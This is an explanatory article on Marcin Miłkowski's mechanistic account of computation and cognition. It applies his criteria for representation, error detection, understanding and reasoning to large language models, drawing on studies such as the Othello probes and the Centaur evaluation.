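# Marcin Miłkowski on whether large language models have cognition

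## Who is Marcin Miłkowski, and how does he explain minds by computation?

Marcin Miłkowski is a Polish philosopher of cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind. He defends computationalism, the view that computation explains cognition, at least in part. Cognition here includes perceiving, remembering, reasoning and understanding language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a difficult test case for this view. They clearly compute, and they can hold conversations, but researchers disagree about whether they have any cognition. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe one camp that credits the models with human-like capacities and another that sees shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to older disagreements about what language and cognition are.

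Miłkowski took his doctorate at Warsaw University in 2005 with a dissertation on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Since then he has worked at the Institute of Philosophy and Sociology of the Polish Academy of Sciences, and he has chaired its Section of Logic and Cognitive Science since 2020, according to his curriculum vitae. His main work is *Explaining the Computational Mind*, which MIT Press published in 2013. It won the Tadeusz Kotarbiński Award for the best book in philosophy, and in 2016 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave him its Herbert A. Simon Award. He has also produced Polish translations of some of the main participants in the debate over machine minds, including Dennett, David Chalmers and John Searle.

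The book starts from models that scientists had built. One is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's program for solving puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Others cover how rats keep track of their position and how crickets find a singing mate, which Barbara Webb modeled with robots. Another is David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 neural network, which learned the past tenses of English verbs from examples, without a programmed rule for adding "-ed". That network is a small and distant ancestor of today's language models. Philosophers argued for decades about whether we can learn anything about minds from such networks, and an earlier primer by Millière and Buckner places language models in that argument.

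Unusually for a philosopher of mind, Miłkowski also builds language software. He spent years on LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, and in 2008 he and its founder, Daniel Naber, won a Sun Microsystems award for it. In a 2010 paper he described LanguageTool as rule-based, meaning that a person writes a pattern of words and grammatical labels that signals a mistake, and the program searches the text for it. He later worked on generating such rules automatically. With Dawid Weiss he released a machine-readable dictionary of Polish word forms, and with Dariusz Jemielniak he edited a two-volume English-Polish dictionary (2014). He announced a Windows version of the English-Polish dictionary on the social network Mastodon in October 2024.

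### How a large language model works

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program runs the network over a very large amount of text and compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a prediction is −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), which is small if the network gave the actual next token a high probability and large if it did not. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Open Education Alberta's *AI.2 Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?*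 notes that a model can follow a description or a few examples to carry out tasks it was not trained for. Developers usually train the model further on example answers, ratings of answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check, but nobody writes grammar rules for it like those in LanguageTool. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it reaches a stopping point.

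### Explaining by mechanism

Miłkowski's account of how to explain what such a system or a brain does belongs to a movement in the philosophy of science whose members hold that biologists and neuroscientists explain mainly by finding mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose joint activity produces the phenomenon being explained. For example, we explain how the heart pumps blood by identifying its chambers and valves, what each of them does, and how they are connected. A mechanistic explanation is computational if the mechanism processes information.

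Miłkowski summarises his account in a 2013 conference paper, *A Mechanistic Account of Computational Explanation in Cognitive Science*, and develops it at length in the book. A complete explanation of this type has a formal model of the computation and what he calls an instantiation blueprint, which describes the real mechanism at three levels of organisation: its parts, the mechanism by itself, and the mechanism in its surroundings. In practice the explainer has to do four jobs, which can be illustrated with a simple example, a spelling checker.

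The first step is to specify the capacity to be explained. "It knows how to spell" is too vague. A better description is that, given a typed word, the spell checker either accepts it or underlines it and proposes replacements. The description should also include the checker's failures, because otherwise the explanation will be of a capacity that the program does not have. An ordinary checker underlines "recieve" but accepts "form" where the writer meant "from", because "form" is also a word.

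The next step is to describe the checker formally. Let D be its list of words and w the typed word. If w is in D, the checker accepts it. If not, it proposes the words d in D for which the distance δ(w, d) is smallest, where δ counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one word into the other. The proposals depend on what counts as a change. Suppose the program allows a letter to be added, dropped or replaced. Then "recieve" is one change away from "relieve" and two away from "receive", so the checker will propose the wrong word first. If the program also counts swapping two neighbouring letters as a single change, "receive" and "relieve" tie. Both programs underline the same words, so an observer who recorded only the underlining could not tell them apart. The observer can use the formal description to work out which further evidence to collect.

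It does not yet explain how any actual machine does this. Two programs can follow the same definition of δ and produce identical output by different methods, for instance by comparing w with every entry in D or by following a branching tree of letters. The first program slows down in proportion to the size of the dictionary, while the second need not. Damage to the memory will also affect them differently. In the second program, losing a branch near the root of the tree removes a whole group of words that begin with the same letters. So the explainer must show which physical parts hold the letters and the word list, which operations compare them, and that the causes and effects among those parts follow the steps of the formal model.

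For Miłkowski, this physical step also separates real computers from everything else. John Searle once argued that, on a loose enough reading of "computation", the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its molecules would match the program's structure. But a wall has no organised parts whose job is to process text, and a match that an onlooker picks out afterwards doesn't explain what the wall does.

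The last task is to place the mechanism in its surroundings. If somebody writes Polish with the English dictionary switched on, the same spell checker underlines nearly every word, even though nothing in the program has broken. The underlining counts as a correction, and "recieve" as a mistake, because of the checker's place among writers, readers and the people who maintain the word list. Miłkowski applies this to minds as well. How a cognitive system works may depend on its body and its environment, so an explanation that covers only what is inside the skull (or the computer's casing) can miss part of the mechanism.

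Miłkowski's account is one of several competing ones. Brun's *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* compares it with those of Gualtiero Piccinini, Rosa Cao, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross, and finds that many such accounts of computational explanation, though not all, can meet the standards we apply to causal explanations. Readers who think a good formal model can explain something without naming its parts will find Miłkowski's demands too strict. The spelling checker gives some reason to side with him, since the formal model did not explain the speed or the effects of damage. It is harder to say whether every explanation in psychology needs such detail, because the definition of δ is enough for someone who only wants to know why "relieve" came up first.

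### Why computing is not enough

In *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling* (2018), Miłkowski defends the claim that cognition cannot occur without information processing. The claim makes processing necessary for cognition but not sufficient, so his theory allows that many systems, such as spelling checkers, compute without thinking.

*Limits of Computational Explanation of Cognition* (2013) gives the reason, which is that a description of the computation covers only the middle of the mechanism, the part that transforms information. Other kinds of explanation have to cover what the parts are made of, why they work at the speed they do, and how the mechanism interacts with the world. Miłkowski therefore gives up the older doctrine that cognition is independent of the details of the hardware, which had made it easy to speak of the mind as a program that might run on anything. This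 does not commit him to the opposite doctrine, that only living brains can have minds. If the material matters to the explanation, researchers still have to find out, case by case, how much it matters and to which capacity.

He also separates computation from representation. A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that represents, and a target, the thing it represents. On a map, for example, a mark is the vehicle and the church it stands for is the target. Miłkowski rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that there is no computation without representation. For a mechanism to process information in his sense, its parts must be able to take on at least two different states, and the state they are in must affect what happens next. He takes this minimal notion of information from the physicist Donald MacKay. A logic gate in a chip satisfies it. The gate outputs a high voltage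 if both of its inputs are high and a low one otherwise, and we can explain this completely without deciding whether the voltages stand for numbers, letters or nothing.

Miłkowski makes this point while accepting that cognition involves representation. He called a 2019 lecture "Cognition is (mostly) representational. So what?", and in 2024 he and Krystyna Bielecka published a paper subtitled "why mental representation is real". He thinks representation requires additional machinery, including some way for the system itself to detect its errors.

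A language model running on its chips is a computing mechanism by Miłkowski's standards, but given these two separations, that does not show that it has cognition or represents anything. If computing were enough for cognition, a spelling checker would have it too. Nor does his theory support the reply that a language model is "just computing" and therefore cannot think, because in his view brains compute too. On his account, whether a model has cognition or represents anything depends on which further mechanisms, if any, training has produced inside it.

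### What he has said about language models

This last application is an inference from the general theory. Miłkowski has rarely commented directly on language models, and no verdict of his on whether they have cognition has turned up in print, in a talk or in a post. His own list of publications and talks, whose latest dated entries are from 2025, has no title that mentions them. None of the 18 papers listed under his name in PhilSci-Archive, an open repository for the philosophy of science, mentions them in its title either (*Items where Author is "Miłkowski, Marcin"*). Papers on other subjects may still discuss them.

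A talk and a handbook chapter by Miłkowski come close to addressing whether large language models have cognition. On 28 September 2019 he spoke to a conference of translators on "Granice tłumaczenia (maszynowego) bez rozumienia", or "The limits of (machine) translation without understanding". The subject is relevant to language models because Google researchers had designed the transformer, the type of network on which most of today's models rest, for machine translation two years earlier. But the talk came three years before ChatGPT, so its title can't safely be read as a judgment on the systems of 2026. The 2024 chapter, *Comparing Prediction and Explanation in Computational Models*, compares theoretical neuroscience with language technology and bears on what a model's success at prediction can show.

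Miłkowski has also produced older work on artificial intelligence in general. It includes a 2008 talk on whether the knowledge of androids is knowledge, survey chapters on artificial intelligence from 2012 and 2016, a 2016 radio interview titled "Machine thinking has a future", and a recorded 2018 discussion of whether robots could have free will. In 2022 he published data from a study of Alan Turing's writings that used distributional semantics, which estimates the meaning of words from the words that appear near them. Language models take the same idea much further, but he used it to study the history of ideas. He also sat on the programme committee of Gen-AI 2024, a conference in Lisbon.

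In the Mastodon posts with media attached that he published between May 2024 and October 2025, Miłkowski announces papers, seminars, the dictionary and a program for moving Kindle notes into PDF files, but gives no opinion on language models. His current grant, worth 1,090,120 złoty, is for a project listed as "Theorizing the Mind: A Cognitive Metascience Approach" in *Lista wniosków OPUS zakwalifikowanych do finansowania w ramach konkursu OPUS 29* (2025), the award list of Poland's National Science Centre (NCN). The title suggests a study of how scientists build theories of the mind.

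## Do language models represent, understand or reason by his criteria?

Miłkowski and his co-authors set three conditions for representation. An internal state must resemble its target in structure, the system must succeed because of that resemblance, and the system must be able to detect its own mistakes about the target. They developed these conditions mainly for brains, but in *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) allow that artificial systems could in principle meet them. They give no similar list for understanding or reasoning, so the answers to those two questions are less definite.

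### Resemblance as information

Miłkowski starts from semantic information, which can be true or false of something. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication does not cover truth, because it deals only with how probable each message is. *Correspondence Theory of Semantic Information* (Miłkowski 2020, in print 2023) proposes that one thing carries semantic information about another if their structures correspond. A short summary, *Correspondence Is Information*, gives the example of Canaletto's painting of Castle Square in Warsaw, which was so detailed that people could rebuild demolished houses from it.

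His definition, which he adapts from Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman, compares two classifications. A classification sorts particular things (tokens) into kinds (types). For the painting, one classification might sort the buildings by properties such as having three storeys, and the other might sort the painted shapes by properties such as showing three rows of windows. A function f∧ pairs each type of building with a type of shape. A function f∨ leads from each painted shape b back to the building it depicts. The match is perfect if, for every type a and every shape b,

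f∨(b) is of type a if and only if b is of type f∧(a).

In other words, a building has three storeys exactly when its painted shape shows three rows of windows. Few real likenesses are that accurate, so Miłkowski defines a looser relation, which he calls infocorrespondence. A token may belong to a type to some degree, and the condition has to hold for only some of the tokens and types.

Miłkowski's condition for carrying semantic information is very easy to satisfy. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that anything resembles anything else in some respect, and Miłkowski accepts that correspondences are everywhere. For example, one picture can show a landscape and also hide a spy's face. Semantic information also needs no user or producer. A language model's internal states therefore carry semantic information about many things, but we can learn little about its mind from this alone.

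### A likeness that causes success

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) distinguish representations from idle resemblances by requiring that the resemblance cause the system's success. They use James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some background conditions, intervening on X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely the vehicle resembles its target, and Y is how well the system does its job.

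Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat. Place cells in its hippocampus tend to fire together in a pattern that mirrors the distances between locations, so the pattern works as a map. They imagine an experimenter who distorts the map of a maze the rat has learned. If the map's likeness to the maze helps the rat find food, the rat should get worse at finding it, by an amount that depends on the distortion.

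A critic can reply that the experimenter has changed only the rat's brain, so the map's structure is the cause, not its likeness to the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that changing the map changes what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze. If somebody rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would find its food again. The map's structure therefore has no stable relation to success, but its likeness to the maze does, at least up to a point, because a map that copied every detail would be impractical to use, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts badly.

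Gładziejewski and Miłkowski contrast such maps with detectors. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating. The strip's possible shapes also mirror the possible temperatures, so the philosopher Alex Morgan has argued that detectors and structural representations are the same thing. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that we could scramble which shape goes with which temperature, and the thermostat would still work as long as each shape switched the heating correctly. The thermostat therefore doesn't depend on the resemblance, whereas a map becomes useless when scrambled.

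This reply is weaker than it looks. The scrambled thermostat works only because something has adjusted the switch to the new shapes, and a reader adjusted in the same way could use a scrambled map. The problem matters for neural networks because training jointly shapes their internal states and the operations that read those states.

Their other contrast concerns control. Landmarks control the route of someone who crosses a city by turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, while the route of someone using satellite navigation depends on what happens inside the device. Structural representations are like the device because the system can run them ahead of events or without current input. For example, a rat's place cells fire in sequence while it sleeps or plans a route.

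Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be more than a detector. As Artiga (2026) explains, liberal views count detectors as genuine representations, and the 2017 paper belongs to the stricter side. Miłkowski's own position is less strict than this suggests. In *Madness Rather Than Method*, also from 2017, he criticised Gładziejewski for holding that only structural representations are genuine, and suggested a more pluralist account. Mamak and Miłkowski also reject, at least in its strong form, the requirement that a representation keep working when it is cut off from its target.

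### Detecting one's own errors

The remaining condition comes from Miłkowski's work with Krystyna Bielecka. Jerry Fodor observed that both he and Macbeth make mistakes but can recover from them, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet can't tell it from a fly. Bielecka and Miłkowski set out this idea in a 2020 chapter and develop it in *Representationalism and Rationality*. The psychologist Mark Bickhard had already made it a test for theories of representation, and Miłkowski returned to Bickhard's theory, interactivism, in the 2025 paper "Interactivism mechanized".

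Bielecka and Miłkowski's example of a device that fails the test is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The governor responds when the engine runs too fast, but it cannot detect that its measurement is wrong. A better controller could compare two independent speed gauges and respond when their readings differ. They count detecting a discrepancy towards representation only if a later process responds to the accuracy of the state and not merely to its physical properties.

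Checks of this kind test for consistency, but representations may be consistent with each other and still be false. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book about misrepresentation, discusses cases where the pursuit of coherence seems to produce false representations, and argues that these counterexamples are only apparent. The worry applies to language models because they can invent a book, an author and a plot that fit together perfectly.

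Mamak and Miłkowski explain how a brain could carry out such checks. The same pattern of activity can be classified in several ways at once, for example by shape in one visual pathway and by motion in another. Each classification provides a separate channel of information about the world, and a mechanism that compares the channels can detect a mismatch.

They apply this framework to representational similarity analysis, which researchers use on both brains and artificial networks. A researcher shows a subject a banana and an armadillo, records the pattern of activity each one produces, and computes 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns. Doing this for every pair of objects gives a table of dissimilarities, which the researcher can compare with a table from another brain or a network. Tables from humans and macaques overlap substantially, and animate and inanimate objects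 form separate clusters.

Mamak and Miłkowski take such results as evidence of correspondence but not proof of representation. The table records only overall distances, so it omits details such as how the parts of an object relate to the whole. The units a scanner records are probably not the ones the brain works with. Most importantly, the method does not show that any later process uses the pattern or checks it for errors. A match between a language model's table and a human's would not show this either.

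Bielecka and Miłkowski also comment on neural networks, though not on language models by name. They write that learning from data does not by itself give a network intentionality, the property of being about something. Training computes a discrepancy between expected and actual values, but the data structure it adjusts need not represent anything. They add that many networks no longer detect discrepancies after training, because they stay unchanged while people use them. A network that constantly updated its values could track accuracy.

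The controller with two speed gauges detects errors without rewiring itself. It needs only a part that compares the readings. By their own example, a network with fixed parameters could detect errors too, if training had built such a comparison into it. The remark seems to count against most deployed language models because their parameters are fixed, but researchers would have to look inside the models to find out whether they make this comparison.

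### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the best-known attempt to look inside in this way, researchers studied a small network of the same type as a language model, trained on the board game Othello. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Neither Bielecka and Miłkowski nor Mamak and Miłkowski discuss this network, so the verdicts here are inferences from their theory.

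In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network on about 20 million computer-generated games. Each game was only a list of moves such as "D3", and the network received neither a board nor the rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from another copy's training games, then tested that copy on games that began with that move. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

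Next they trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the colour of each square from the main network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a game). At best, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they used an untrained network. A simpler linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, misclassified more than 20%.

They then altered the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, repeated the change at each later layer, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mismatched moves fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. Even for boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

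Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found later in 2023 that a linear probe can read the board very well after all if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In 2024, interpretability researchers reported on the forum LessWrong that the network computes the board largely through many narrow rules, each covering a few squares. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but allowed the same next moves as the real position.

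The network easily meets the condition of correspondence. It does not meet Barwise and Seligman's strict definition, because the probe makes some errors, but it does meet the looser one, infocorrespondence. That definition is so permissive that the untrained network probably meets it too.

There is also good evidence that the network depends on the likeness. When Li and colleagues altered its activations, it chose moves that suited the altered board. Those choices would be wrong in the actual game, by roughly the 2.7 moves that separate the two boards, but they would be right if someone had changed the real board in the same way. This is like the example of the rat and the rebuilt maze, except that Li and colleagues carried out the experiment. Vafa's result also fits, because Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect a useful map to leave out what its user does not need.

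It is open to dispute whether the board state is more than a set of detectors. The narrow rules suggest 64 separate indicators, each responding to the list of moves. But whether a move is legal depends on how discs line up, so the network has to combine the indicators according to the geometry of the board. It can also continue from its own predicted moves without an outside game to follow, which resembles a rat planning a route.

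Error detection is the weakest part of the case. When the researchers imposed an impossible board, the network's predictions followed it, even though the list of moves still in the input contradicted it. That suggests the network made no effective comparison between the board and the moves. But the experiment was not a fair test, because the researchers overwrote the board state at one layer after another. A better test would change the state once and search for activations that respond specifically to the conflict. The Othello network has a structured internal state and uses it, but by Miłkowski's criteria it does not yet qualify as representing the board, and won't until someone finds such activations.

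Unlike this network, a chatbot can write out its working, read it back, run a program and correct its answer when the program fails. The written text and the program's output act a little like two speed gauges. If the corrections depend on whether the earlier answer was accurate, the model, text and tools together could meet the condition even where a single pass through the network does not.

### Concepts and understanding

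Understanding something takes more than representing it. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) offers a recent account of what more it might take, examining how people use concepts when they plan or think about what is not in front of them. Margolis, in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, explains that for Shea a concept is both a label that we can combine freely with others in working memory and a link to more specialised systems. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates the two roles with lavender. We can infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple, but the concept also draws on what we have learned from experience with lavender.

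A language model is clearly good at the combining, but it is less clear what other systems it has to connect to. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea reports Fisher's point that language models lack many of the systems that humans use for simulation, and do not seem to have sensory and motor representations or a cognitive map of space. The point about space may need qualifying, because Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to read the approximate coordinates of real places from the activations of Llama 2 models. By Miłkowski's standards, this establishes that the activations correspond to places, but a cognitive map would also have to guide what the model does.

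Miłkowski's "The interface mind" came out in 2025 in *Philosophical Psychology*. Shea (2025) wrote an overview of his own book for a symposium in the same journal. Miłkowski's title echoes Shea's but does not show what Miłkowski thinks of Shea's account or whether he would extend it to language models.

Two other works by Miłkowski mention understanding in their titles. In 2024, he and Wiktor Rorot published a chapter defending "predictive understanding" as a case in conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts. If predicting well were a way of understanding, there would be a strong case that language models understand, but the title doesn't specify whether the understanding belongs to scientists or to the systems they study. The title of his 2019 talk on machine translation implies that a program can translate to some extent without understanding, but it doesn't rule out a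 program that understands.

### Reasoning

Some software that turns scanned pages into text fills in an unreadable letter by using the letters around it. Mamak and Miłkowski describe this as inference, and say that correspondence drives "a kind of reasoning" here. A language model that predicts the next word from the words before it would then reason in the same sense, though this sense is very weak, since it also covers such software.

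A more demanding standard is instrumental rationality, or choosing suitable means to one's goals. Bielecka and Miłkowski count anything that can pursue goals as an agent, and they do not require explicit reasoning or awareness for instrumental rationality. They use this standard to argue for representation, with the example of Alice, who waits at a stop for a bus that the company cancelled the day before. A rational person who represented her situation correctly would not wait there, so Alice is either irrational or mistaken about the bus. We have good reason to think she is rational, so she misrepresents her situation. They make the same argument about a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has taken away.

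Extending the argument to a language model that works as a programming agent requires evidence that the agent is rational, because the argument starts from that premise and Bielecka and Miłkowski insist that it needs empirical support. Suppose the model saves a file in a folder and later looks for it there, with no information that the user has deleted it. The most natural explanation is that the model misrepresents where the file is, but its failure needs no such explanation if it merely follows a routine that usually works. Evidence that the model changes its plan appropriately when the folder turns out to be empty, across many different tasks, would help support the premise.

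### Do words need contact with things?

Even a model that passed all these tests would face an older objection, the symbol grounding problem. Critics say that when a model trained only on text uses the word "lavender", the word is not about lavender, because the model has never seen or smelled it. Bielecka and Miłkowski say that machine learning does not directly address this problem.

Defenders of the models can answer that text carries usable structure, and Miłkowski's account of information gives them some support. He points out that two translations of the *Iliad* carry information about each other because they are similar, which requires no direct contact between them. Even detectors can work through indirect links. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give the example of bacteria that follow magnetic north and so reach the oxygen-free water they need. The people who wrote the training text had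 seen towns and flowers, and the patterns in their writing partly mirror how those things are related. The Othello network shows that a model trained only on symbols can recover such a structure well enough to use it.

The reply does not explain why the structure is about one thing and not another. Miłkowski himself says that we must ground a classification before we can use the information it carries. The lists of Othello moves would fit a game played with coins just as well as one played with discs. They would also fit a board whose labelled squares were laid out in mirror image. This hardly matters for a game, because the relations between squares and moves are nearly all there is to know. It matters more for lavender, if part of our understanding of its smell does not consist of relations that people write down.

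The three conditions also leave a gap, because a system can detect errors by comparing its own states with one another, and all of those states might come from text. Miłkowski raised a related problem in a 2015 talk, "Does System-Detectable Error Imply Methodological Solipsism?", where he asked whether a theory like his shuts the mind off from the world. Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that it does not, because they think the content of a state depends partly on things outside the agent. It follows that probes and interventions inside a network cannot settle what its states are about, and that researchers also have to trace how those states are connected to the world. Many current models process images or act through tools, which connects them to the world in ways that text alone does not. On Miłkowski's account, such a connection would matter much only if it let the model find out that what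 it had written about the world was wrong.

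## What can a language model's behaviour show about its cognition?

Researchers usually judge whether a language model has an ability from its behaviour, by setting it tasks and scoring its answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this practice for abilities ranging from sorting spam to working out what another person is thinking. People use the results to judge both whether the model has a cognitive capacity of its own and whether it explains how humans exercise theirs. A good score can be evidence for one of these claims without being evidence for the other.

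### Predicting and explaining

Miłkowski's 2024 chapter in the Routledge handbook compares prediction and explanation in theoretical neuroscience and language technology. A company that sells a translation program needs good translations, whatever method produces them, while a neuroscientist who models the brain wants to know how the brain works. But according to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, neuroscientists increasingly care about prediction, and machine-learning researchers increasingly look for causal explanations.

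Miłkowski (2015), in *Evaluating Artificial Models of Cognition*, had already argued that the right standard for a model depends on its use. He borrows three grades of validity from Bernard Zeigler's theory of simulation. A model is replicatively valid if it reproduces the data researchers already have, and predictively valid if it also correctly predicts new data. It is structurally valid if its inner workings correspond to those of the real system. For Miłkowski, only a structurally valid model fully explains its target. A jet, for example, can fly but is a bad model of how birds fly.

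Miłkowski gives an example from human reasoning. People accept the inference "if p then q; p; therefore q" slightly more readily than "if p then q; not q; therefore not p". A program could imitate this by applying both rules perfectly and then deleting 20% of the conclusions it reached by the second. It might predict people's answers well, but there is no reason to think that people reason perfectly and then discard some of their conclusions.

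To assess a model, we have to know which parts its makers mean to correspond to the target. Miłkowski calls these parts the intended focus and the rest scaffolding. For example, Spaun, a simulated brain that performs eight tasks, runs on Java software, but the Java is scaffolding, so its absence from real brains doesn't count against the model. He warns that focus and scaffolding are hard to separate in a program with thousands of rules, and that we can't safely call such a program structurally valid without analysing it in detail. The problem must be worse for a language model, which has billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. Miłkowski argues similarly in *Wyjaśnianie w kognitywistyce* ("Explanation in cognitive science") that after training a neural network that models some ability, we still have to explain which processes inside it handle the information.

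There is also a statistical reason for caution. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice points out that researchers often deliberately bias predictive models to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. The model that predicts best may therefore misrepresent the process that produced the data.

Some philosophers reject this ranking of explanation over prediction. On Robert Cummins's functionalist account, a model explains a capacity if it produces the right output for new input. Nefdt (2024), in *Computational Approaches to Language*, argues that philosophers of linguistics are wrong to put explanation first, and that computational models built for practical use belong within linguistic theory. That seems reasonable if a linguist wants to know which sentences speakers will accept. It does not help explain how speakers judge those sentences, because different methods can give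 the same output, as with the two spelling checkers.

### A capacity without an explanation

In the 2015 paper, Miłkowski deliberately leaves open whether a computer simulation of cognition is itself cognitive. He notes that a simulated storm lacks many features of real rain, but that some researchers think cognition is more like jazz improvisation, since a computer's improvisation, as Dennett observed, contains the same information as a real one. Miłkowski's criteria therefore concern what a model explains, and a model that fails them might still have a cognitive capacity of its own.

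Clock arithmetic provides a clean example. In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. We do the same with p = 12 when we work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network learned to answer correctly for pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. When the researchers looked inside, they found that it treats numbers as angles. It computes sines and cosines of wa and wb, where a and b are the inputs and w is a multiple of 2π/p, and combines them by using identities such as

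cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct, and adds up the scores for several values of w.

The network can clearly do clock arithmetic, but it is a poor model of how humans do it, because most people would add ten and five and take away twelve. Conversely, a simulation of a rat's brain might explain how rats find their way around a maze, even though the computer running it can't navigate.

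### Centaur and the two-step task

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented a language model called Centaur as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 further on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), Hussain, Mata and Wulff call language models in general arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available.

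Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examined whether Centaur's success shows that it works as people do. LAPITHS is their evaluation framework. They concentrated on one experiment, the two-step task. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may or may not give treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly.

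Suppose a rocket makes its rarer trip and the player finds treasure there. A player who just repeats what worked will choose the same rocket again. A player who plans will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to return to that planet. Such a player values each rocket by the formula

Q(rocket) = Σ T(rocket, planet) × V(planet),

where T is the chance that the rocket reaches a planet, V is the value of being there, and the sum covers both planets. People use a mixture of the two strategies.

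Da Pelo and colleagues tested five general-purpose models without training them on Psych-101. They gave each model a file about the task's rewards and compared its choices with 300 human decisions. The score is the average of the training penalty, −log p, where p is now the model's probability for the person's choice, so lower is better.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 |
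| GPT-4o with the file | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with the file | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek R1 with the file | 0.58 |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 |

Centaur still came first, but its lead over Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the five models' probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times, whereas Centaur's score comes directly from its probabilities.

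A bigger problem is that the file listed, for each trial, which aliens would hand over treasure, something human players could not know. When the researchers removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, hardly better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that a system can come close to Centaur's score by using information that no human player had, so the score is weak evidence about mechanisms. It does not show that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur from the same information.

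Da Pelo and colleagues found something similar with brain scans. Binz and colleagues had used Centaur's internal states to predict brain activity in people doing the task. Da Pelo and colleagues showed ordinary models an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions and asked them to write down such levels for each decision. The answers correlated with the human data at up to 0.93, although the sizes of the numbers were often wrong. Part of the agreement may come from copying the example's general pattern. Centaur's peak correlation of about 0.37 came from a different method, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the result suggests that a high correlation with brain data can be easy to get.

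Finally, they rated Centaur by a formula based on Antonio Lieto's Minimal Cognitive Grid:

P = 0.5S + 0.25G + 0.25M.

Here S measures how far the model shares the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people, G is the range of abilities it covers, and M is how well its behaviour matches theirs. Centaur scored 0.96 for M and 0.37 for G but only 0.17 for S, for a total of 0.42. S is low because of how Centaur did on four conditions. Da Pelo and colleagues judged that it keeps information available between the first choice and the reward, but does not learn from each reward as it plays, does not combine T and V as a planner would, and has no human-like limit on its working memory.

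Two of these negative judgments are open to question because Da Pelo and colleagues based them on Centaur's general design, not on a search inside it. They say that Centaur does not learn during the task because its parameters stay fixed. But its input contains the history of the session, and it might keep running estimates of value in its activations. They also say that it has no explicit representation of T, but researchers found the Othello network's representation of the board only by examining its activations. If Centaur met both conditions, the same formula would give it about 0.75. Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights in the formula, and the total stayed between 0.32 and 0.51, but they did not vary the yes-or-no judgments.

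Da Pelo and colleagues cite Miłkowski's 2013 book to support modelling structure as well as behaviour. They also conclude that systems such as GPT-5 are not cognitive in a structural sense, because these systems don't explain how humans reason and plan. Miłkowski's 2015 criteria support, at most, the weaker conclusion that such systems explain human cognition poorly.

### When failure misleads

Low scores can also mislead. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance (how well a system does on a task) from competence (its computational capacity to do well under ideal conditions). A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite having it. Researchers who test language models often remember the first possibility but forget the second.

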